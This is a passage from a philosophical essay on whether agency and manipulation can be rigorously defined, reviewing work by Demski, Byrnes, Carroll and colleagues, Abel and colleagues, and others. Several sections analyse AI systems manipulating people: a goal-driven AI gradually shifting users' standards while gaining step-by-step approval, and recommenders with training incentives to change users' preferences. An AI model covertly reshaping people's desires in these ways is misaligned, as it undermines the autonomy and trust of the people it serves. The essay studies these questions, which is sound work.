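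If Bob came to understand the world better than Alice does, her Vingean agency would disappear. Demski says that ants have very little of it from his perspective because he knows how they find the food in his house. They have more if he ignores that knowledge and just expects them to find it. Observers with different knowledge will therefore disagree about how much agency something has. Byrnes points out that this need not be a fault, because temperature is also a concept for observers who can't track every particle.

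The definition correctly counts a chess grandmaster as an agent, because her victory is easier to predict than her moves. It also counts the paperclip maker, and the second Mara if her betting is clever enough.

In a reply to Byrnes, Demski adds a condition on how people change their minds. He starts from a principle proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, on which people should trust their own future opinions:

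probability she gives a claim now, if she learns that she will later give it probability r = r

Demski calls a process that changes a person's mind "legitimate" if the person's present opinions follow this principle with respect to it. Suppose Mara learns that a month of studying gambling would leave her 90 per cent sure that it was bad for her. She could reasonably become 90 per cent sure today. If she learns instead that an implant would leave her 90 per cent sure that gambling was the best way to live, she has no reason to change her mind. Similarly, many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more.

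This condition separates study from brain surgery by using only what Mara trusts now. But people can trust the wrong things. A cult member with complete faith in her leader will regard his sermons as a legitimate influence. Demski does not claim to have explained legitimacy, and expects the full answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes finds the word helpful but doesn't think it amounts to a precise definition.

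### Asking her first

An adviser could find out which influences a person trusts by asking her. Byrnes says her judgement beforehand is what matters, since a successfully brainwashed person would be happy about the brainwashing afterwards. The stranger fails this test if Mara would have refused the implant when asked beforehand.

The rule also handles cases that are difficult for the previous rules. A man who asks a therapist to help him enjoy flying wants her to aim at a particular change in his desires, and the change may be large. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that someone could ask a recommender system to influence her to learn more mathematics.

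But consent in advance is only a prediction. One of Byrnes's commenters observes that some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. Byrnes worries more about gradual change. An AI system with a goal of its own might shift people's standards slightly, get their approval for the next step under the new standards, and repeat. Suppose an adviser asks Mara every month whether he may make her evenings a little more exciting. After five years of agreeing, she might want a life she would have rejected at the start.

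Her adviser could instead ask her at the start to approve the whole five years. Then her earlier judgement would bind her even if she later learned something that gave her good reason to change it. To choose between the two rules, we have to decide whether Mara's earlier or later judgement has authority, and we can't decide that from the advisers' conduct.

Another, more optimistic commenter thinks that if an AI system honestly reported its borderline cases and let people decide, they would get a future they liked very much, even if it wasn't the best possible one. A critic replied that the system might influence which questions people asked. The commenter may still be right about a system with no competing goal, but his proposal relies on people's judgement of each case and doesn't define what they are judging.

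Carroll and colleagues suggest a practical version for social media. A company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its site next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that the company's interests may conflict with the answers, and that following some people's wishes may be unethical.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a single rule. They describe manipulation along four dimensions and examine the difficulties of including each in a definition.

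A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so would increase its reward during training. In a causal model, this appears as a path from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. A recommender can gain from making people easier to predict, but changing them takes time, so a recommender that considers only the next click has less of this incentive.

An incentive to manipulate is not enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, since a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. Counting every intentional influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, since the program's purpose is to change what students believe.

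Carroll and colleagues count a behaviour as intended if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries at random while learning. But researchers disagree about how to measure intent, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires utilities and beliefs that may be hard to find inside a language model.

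*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intent elsewhere, in the system's designers, the product, the user, or the system's foreseeable effects. Foreseeability is closer to the legal idea of negligence than to intent, but it may still be the better standard for a company that pursues profit without caring how its product changes people. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a human manipulator need not be aware of any intention to manipulate, as long as she has an aim and is reckless about how she achieves it.

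Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't.

Guilt trips are a problem for this classification. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point this out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, where they warn against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. A man may know exactly why his mother keeps mentioning her lonely Christmas, resent it, and visit her anyway. Coercion does not describe the case well either. Carroll and colleagues report a definition on which a coercer leaves someone with only one acceptable option, but the son could acceptably stay at home.

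It is also hard to say what a person must be unaware of for a system to count as covert. She might not know how the system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. If not knowing how it makes its decisions is enough, almost every recommender is covert.

The last dimension, harm, again raises the question of what people really want. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes platforms that get users to stay "when they do not want to" and so miss the chance to do the laundry or, over time, lose years to scrolling. But those users also want to see the next video. Calling the lost time a harm therefore means either giving priority to what their thoughtful selves want, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, or using a standard of well-being that doesn't depend on their wishes.

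### Systems that change the preferences they serve

An AI system can also change someone's desires without anyone planning it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe how YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They object that most AI alignment research treats preferences as fixed targets, although people form them partly by interacting with the systems that serve them.

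They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, all of which can change. People often value an option more after choosing it over another, especially if their original preference was weak. Measuring preferences can also change them, much as the wording of the café's menu changed what its customer ordered.

Harms's comparison can show what difference YouTube made to the fan's taste in music, but it can't show that his taste would have been more authentic without it. If he had not used YouTube that weekend, other choices and other people would have shaped his taste.

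Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences develop so that changes are coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in sound beliefs, protected against manipulation and empowering. These are useful aims for a designer, but the list can't define manipulation because one of the aims already mentions it. Reflective endorsement also raises the same questions as the theories of Frankfurt and his critics.

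### Taking the implant out

Combining some of these criteria gives a definition that avoids authentic desires. Under this definition, someone manipulates a person if he deliberately changes what she wants in a way that she doesn't know about and would have refused if she had known. The definition refers only to the desires she had at the time, wherever they came from.

By this definition, the stranger manipulated Mara, assuming she would have refused the implant. The therapist and the mathematics program are not manipulators, provided the people they influence know how they are being influenced. The definition does not cover guilt trips, which are not secret, or recommenders that change people's tastes without planning to. A lawmaker might find those omissions serious, but could write separate rules for them.

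In a harder case, Mara's sister discovers the implant. Mara now loves gambling and would refuse to have the implant removed, so the sister secretly hires a surgeon to take it out. By the definition, the sister manipulates Mara just as the stranger did. That may be right about the sister, since she could have told Mara the truth and let her decide.

But many people would add that the stranger took something from Mara and that her sister gave it back. The definition can't support this, because it treats the desires Mara had before each operation the same way. We also can't use this definition to define self-government as freedom from manipulation. After the second operation, two people have manipulated Mara instead of one, yet she may well govern herself better than she did after the first.

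## Has a rigorous definition been shown to be impossible?

Every definition so far has depended on something the observer must supply, such as a list of goals, a set of variables or a view about what counts as a mistake. Some writers think this is unavoidable. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a desire must cause an action for that action to be intentional, and Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness has an objective measure. Three broader arguments about agency in general challenge different demands among the original four, which were that a definition be precise, classify the clear cases correctly, avoid circularity and give every observer the same verdict.

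### Four properties, four choices

David Abel and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, give the first argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*:

1. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal.
2. An observer can't judge whether a system has any of these properties without first choosing something else.
3. That choice is arbitrary.
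4. Therefore any verdict on whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices.

The four properties come largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. Abel and colleagues support the second premise with examples like these:

| Property | Example | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A person uses a stick | Whether the stick is part of the person |
| Source of action | A wrecking ball knocks down a wall | Which causal variables to include |
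| Goal | A broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees | Which goals count as meaningful |
| Adaptation | A policy responds to different inputs by a fixed rule | Whether a new output is enough, or only a new rule |

The argument is aimed at the demand that observers agree. It doesn't threaten precision, because an observer can state her choices exactly.

The examples are good evidence that observers must choose something, but weaker evidence that the choices are arbitrary. In the last row, two different properties share the name "adaptation". Once an observer says which one she means, everyone can agree on whether the policy has it. Abel and colleagues concede that the boundary may also be a special case, since a person and a person with a stick could be two different systems. It is also hard to think of a sensible set of variables under which the wall would count as knocking itself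 down.

The choice of goal is harder to justify, because many goals fit any behaviour. Yet Abel and colleagues suggest that it would be meaningless to say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also hope that researchers will find principles for choosing frames, perhaps based on how well each frame helps to predict or explain. If one of these principles can be defended, the choice is not arbitrary.

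The examples also do not establish the conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim that many, or nearly all, systems have one of these properties in some frames and lack it in others. That could be true of thermostats even if a person or a grain of sand were classified the same way in every plausible frame, and a definition only has to classify the clear cases correctly. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

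### Is agency relative in the way that velocity is?

Even if agency always depends on a frame, a definition of it could still be rigorous. A train that passes a platform at 30 metres per second is moving at only 10 metres per second relative to a car driving alongside it at 20. *Newtonian dynamics of particles* gives the rule that connects the two figures:

velocity in the new frame = velocity in the old frame − velocity of the new frame relative to the old one

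If the train slows from 30 to 28 metres per second in one second, the driver of the car sees it slow from 10 to 8. She and the people on the platform disagree about its velocity but agree that it lost 2 metres per second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* entry explains that frames in uniform motion are different points of view on the same objective quantities, namely force, mass and acceleration.

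Some definitions of agency already state their full frame of reference. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent as something that can stay within safe limits, persists as an object, and can affect what lies outside it. The definition depends on several explicit choices, including what counts as outside and how far ahead to look, and two systems are comparable only if the observer makes the same choices for both.

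However, velocity also has a rule for converting between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Agency has such rules and constant quantities for some of the observer's choices. When Orseau and colleagues' triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to 1, assuming that agents and devices were equally likely at the start. An observer who initially thought devices ten times as likely as agents can divide by ten to get about 94 to 1. MacDermott and colleagues' score stays the same when an observer rescales the utilities.

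The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is a mixed case. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers programs that shrink the image on a game screen before choosing a move. An engineer can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of its surroundings, and the choice affects which predictions of future reward count as correct.

In Jiang's smallest example, a program has only one action, which earns 1 in half of situations and 0 in the rest. The program can't tell the two kinds of situation apart, so it always predicts 0.5. If the observer draws the boundary between the program and its surroundings so that this limitation belongs to the program, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, and the program is wrong every time. If she draws it so that the limitation belongs to the surroundings, there is only one kind of situation, with a random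 reward, and 0.5 is correct. A standard formula guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 with the second boundary but only −0.5 with the first, although the program earns 0.5 in both cases. Jiang derives a new guarantee that gives 0.5 wherever the observer draws the boundary.

Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's paper as evidence that the boundary matters. The paper is also evidence that some important facts don't depend on the boundary, though Jiang assumes that there is an agent and that it receives a reward.

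No known rule converts one observer's odds into another's when they consider different lists of goals. The observer who left the triangle's real destination off her list got odds of 2,300 to 1 in favour of a device. An observer whose list includes the destination can't calculate her own odds from that figure and has to start again from the triangle's moves. The same is true when two observers describe a system with different causal variables.

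Physicists also had to work out which frames to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ludwig Lange's 1885 solution. Any one or two moving particles travel in straight lines in some frame, so saying that they do tells us nothing about them. Lange therefore used three particles, free of outside forces and moving in different directions, to fix the frame. The claim that a fourth free particle also moves in a straight line in that frame is then a prediction that could turn out to be false.

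McGregor and colleagues' result that every non-random system can be described as an agent resembles the fact that any single particle moves in a straight line in some frame of reference. Lange solved the problem for particles by using three to fix the frame and then testing a fourth. An observer could try the same with agency by choosing a definition that fits undisputed cases, such as a person, a mouse and a stone, and then applying it to a thermostat. But all the frames that pass Lange's test agree on whether the fourth particle moves in a straight line, whereas definitions that agree about the mouse may disagree about the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues' definition and Biehl and Virgo's, for example, disagree once someone rewires the thermostat.

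So the comparison with velocity shows that a relative definition can be exact, but not that agency is as orderly as velocity. The missing rules may still be found. Newton knew that the laws of motion are the same in all uniformly moving frames, but the concept of an inertial frame didn't appear until more than 150 years after his death.

### Real patterns

Dennett would object to the word "arbitrary" for another reason. His story of the Martian was meant to show that a pattern can be real even if an observer can see it only by taking a particular stance. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to an exact mathematical result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

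In their theory, the observer decides where the system ends and which conditions count as its goal. The system is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it stays within those conditions forever. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs change consistently with what the system senses, and they always imply that its goal is being met.

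Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on, and the room cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24. An observer who takes the goal to be a temperature between 19 and 25 degrees can read "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24. Both ranges lie within the goal, and each change of state fits the latest temperature. If the heater breaks and the room keeps getting colder, no such reading fits the real room, so the observer can't choose whether the thermostat achieves the goal she chose for it.

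Virgo and colleagues conclude that the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system. This is a good reply to the third premise of Abel and colleagues' argument, but it does not answer the second, because the observer still has to choose a goal.

A real pattern may also not be enough for agency. A doorstop is a good regulator if its goal is to keep a door open. Because it has only one state, an observer has to attribute to it a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues. But they don't offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is, and without one the theorem doesn't distinguish the detective from the doorstop.

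They suggest several ways to remove the dependence on an observer. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving the goal at once. Everyone would then have the same catalogue, but it would still include the doorstop. Another is to rate the interpretations numerically, which requires choosing how to rate them. A biologist might instead prioritise the goal of continuing to exist, which would favour bacteria over machines, as Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement of metabolism does.

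### Does agency need an uncaused will?

Byrnes's argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is mainly about self-government and manipulation:

1. People picture the will as the starting point of a person's actions, with nothing causing it.
2. Everyday ideas of agency and manipulation depend on this picture.
3. The picture is false, because everyone's desires have causes.
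4. Therefore these ideas may not match anything that a precise theory could describe.

Byrnes traces this picture of agency to how people predict one another. When we watch a man pick up a cup of coffee, we can't predict every movement of his hand, but we expect him to end up drinking. We treat the unpredictability as part of the man, not as a result of our ignorance, and we say that he wants to drink. Learning what caused a person's desire can then seem to reduce their agency. Byrnes says, for example, that he might feel like a puppet of the hormone his empty stomach releases.

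We treat manipulation the same way. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and stop there, as if nothing had caused Bob's desires.

If Byrnes is right, the problem is requiring a definition to fit the clear cases, because our sense of which cases are clear comes from a mistake. His view also makes it harder for observers to agree, since he argues that the better an observer can model someone, the less sense it makes for her to say that the person is exercising agency. He worries that a highly capable AI system would see people as predictable objects and have no use for the concept of manipulation.

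The step from the third line to the fourth is the weak one. The word "sunrise" comes from a false picture in which the sun goes round the earth, but an almanac can still give the time of sunrise to the minute. Byrnes acknowledges that although everyday ideas about physics are also wrong in places, many of them correspond imperfectly to concepts in real physics.

One commenter on Byrnes's review proposes a replacement from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices like thermostats. A system controls for something if it pushes the gap between the actual value and a target value towards zero. This definition does not require an uncaused will. Byrnes agrees that some well-defined concepts overlap with the everyday idea of wanting, but he considers it pointless to argue about whether one of them is what people really meant. His argument is therefore compatible with a precise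 definition of goal-directedness.

Another commenter defines deception without mentioning free will. On this definition, one person deceives another if he tells her something false or misleading, which predictably gives her a false belief, and she then acts on it in a way that serves his preferences. This covers Bob's lie about the button but not the second Mara's implanted wish, because the stranger didn't have to tell her anything. Byrnes thinks the definition relies on two ideas he had already considered, that the deceiver is aiming at what the other person will come to want and that an onlooker who sympathised with her would disapprove.

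People can be almost certain that a mathematical definition of a sock is possible in principle, even if they have never seen one. In the same exchange, Byrnes explains that his account of free will is meant to show readers that they can't be equally confident about manipulation, which may or may not correspond to something real. He calls it his "current guess" that no precise concept exists, or at least none useful for aligning AI. That guess rests as much on the proposals he reviewed and rejected as on his argument about free will.

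### Must a problem-solver protect its own parts?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably does exist. His argument runs:

1. A general problem-solver works by splitting a problem into subproblems and giving each to a part of itself that can solve problems in general.
2. A part could sometimes do its own job better by taking over other parts or overwriting their goals.
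3. If the parts did this freely, the whole system would fail at complicated problems.
4. Therefore any general problem-solver that works must have something that stops its parts from manipulating one another.

Wentworth suspects that different systems would arrive at the same solution, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it. He admits that his argument gives almost no information about what the solution is.

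Byrnes answers with the example of a wet wool sweater. He wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry it, but only a dryer hot enough to shrink the sweater would work that fast. The part of his mind that is working on the drying doesn't solve this by deleting his wish to look nice. Byrnes explains this by saying that minds don't have such separate parts. He compares making a plan to looking at a big painting, where we focus on one patch at a time but interpret it in light of the rest. The wish to look nice stays in the background and determines which plans seem good.

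Wentworth objected that deleting the wish wouldn't help to dry the sweater. He saw the danger as drying taking attention away from other goals, as often happens when people get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes replied that people usually notice later that they didn't get what they wanted, and learn from it. For AI, he drew only the familiar lesson that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, notice when it has gone against them, and do better next time.

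Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, he may not have answered the argument. As another commenter points out, a mind that does one thing at a time still has to avoid undermining its other goals. Someone who needs to buy food will set herself a reminder, but she won't consider making herself ill so that she is hungrier at the shop. That difference needs an explanation, and the comparison with a painting mostly just describes it.

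Even so, a system may be able to protect its parts without any notion of manipulation. A third commenter suggests giving each part a restricted problem. A part that plans a trip to the shop has options such as turning left at the traffic lights, but brainwashing its owner isn't one of them. Like a pocket calculator, it leaves other goals alone because it has no option to interfere with them.

A more serious difficulty is that the parts of one system exist to serve a larger task. The system should drop a subgoal that stops being useful, so whatever protects the parts has to allow some changes of goal and block others, and it can do this according to which changes serve the larger task. Mara's desires were not assigned to her as part of a larger task, so there is no such standard for judging whether the stranger was entitled to change them. Wentworth's argument is a reason to expect some rule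 for cooperation inside a mind, but it would take a further argument to show that the same rule applies between people.

### Tables, democracies and living things

According to the last argument, agency is more like being a table or a democracy than like having a velocity:

1. Some concepts have no defining property, and things fall under them by having enough of a loose cluster of traits.
2. Agency is one of these concepts.
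3. Therefore agency has no defining property for a definition to state.

Agency seems hard to define for the same reason tables are. Most tables have legs and a flat top that people put things on, but some fold out from a wall and have no legs, and a stool with a flat top is not a table. Of two traits associated with agency, self-maintenance and planning, a bacterium has only the first and a chess program has only the second. A definition that requires both traits excludes the bacterium and the program, while one that requires either trait includes them.

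Researchers use "agency" for different clusters of features. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) contrasts biological accounts based on self-maintenance, AI accounts that count thermostats as agents, and its own narrower concept, which involves deliberating with a model of the world. It does not claim that any of these is the only correct one. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the important features of an agent include its budget, its authority and the oversight it is under. These features matter to engineers who run software agents, but they do not apply to bacteria.

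The argument is a challenge to any definition meant to be both precise and a good fit, because any sharp line through a cluster will seem wrong somewhere. But a definition can be precise without naming a single defining property. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, and one observer could define an agent as anything with at least five of them, while another might require only four. Both rules correctly count a person, who has all seven, as an agent and exclude a grain of sand, which has none. The observers will disagree only about things with exactly four. The cluster view is therefore a better argument against looking for the one true definition than against adopting an exact one for a particular purpose.

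The second premise is also open to dispute, since what looks like a loose cluster may have a deeper explanation that nobody has found yet. *We are confused about agency* and the replies to it debate this question. The essay compares agency with biological life. Living things have much in common, including DNA and a history of natural selection, but work by many different mechanisms. The writer expects agency to be similar, and doubts that there will be an elegant theory of "bounded" agents, meaning those with limited computing power.

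One critic compares the situation to physics before Einstein, when equations that used space and time made accurate predictions but a much better theory had yet to be found. He thinks the problems with the standard theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, are clues to its replacement. Another critic adds that a good theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the agents' limits are removed. *We are confused about agency* replies that any such theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition gives no reason to think one exists.

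Neither comparison shows whether agency can be rigorously defined, but the example of life is encouraging either way. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, but they have exact accounts of inheritance and natural selection. Similarly, researchers could have exact theories of planning or adaptation even if "agent" remained as loosely defined as "table".

### What would a proof have to show?

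None of the three arguments proves that a rigorous definition is impossible. Abel and colleagues say they haven't proved it, Byrnes offers a guess, and the main evidence for the cluster view is that many people have looked for a defining property without finding one. Their failure would be stronger evidence if able people had been trying for a long time, but most of the formal definitions in the literature are recent, and several failed because of specific problems that later ones corrected.

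The proofs in this area are narrower than a general impossibility result. Armstrong and Mindermann proved, for example, that a person's reward function can't be recovered from her behaviour alone. Their theorem doesn't rule out a definition that also uses her history, her brain or an explicit assumption about what counts as a mistake.

For comparison, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of conditions. His proof was possible because he stated each condition mathematically. Nobody has done this for the four demands on a definition of agency. The demand that a definition fit the clear cases would be especially hard to state mathematically, because it refers to what people already recognise as an agent.

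Taken literally, the four demands are also too easy to meet. If people agree on the clear cases, someone could list them and define an agent as anything on the list. That definition would be precise, would get every clear case right, wouldn't mention agency and would give every observer the same answer. But it wouldn't help with a new kind of machine, or with the second Mara, who isn't a clear case. A proof of impossibility would therefore have to be about definitions that help with cases people haven't settled, which is close to what Carnap meant by fruitfulness.
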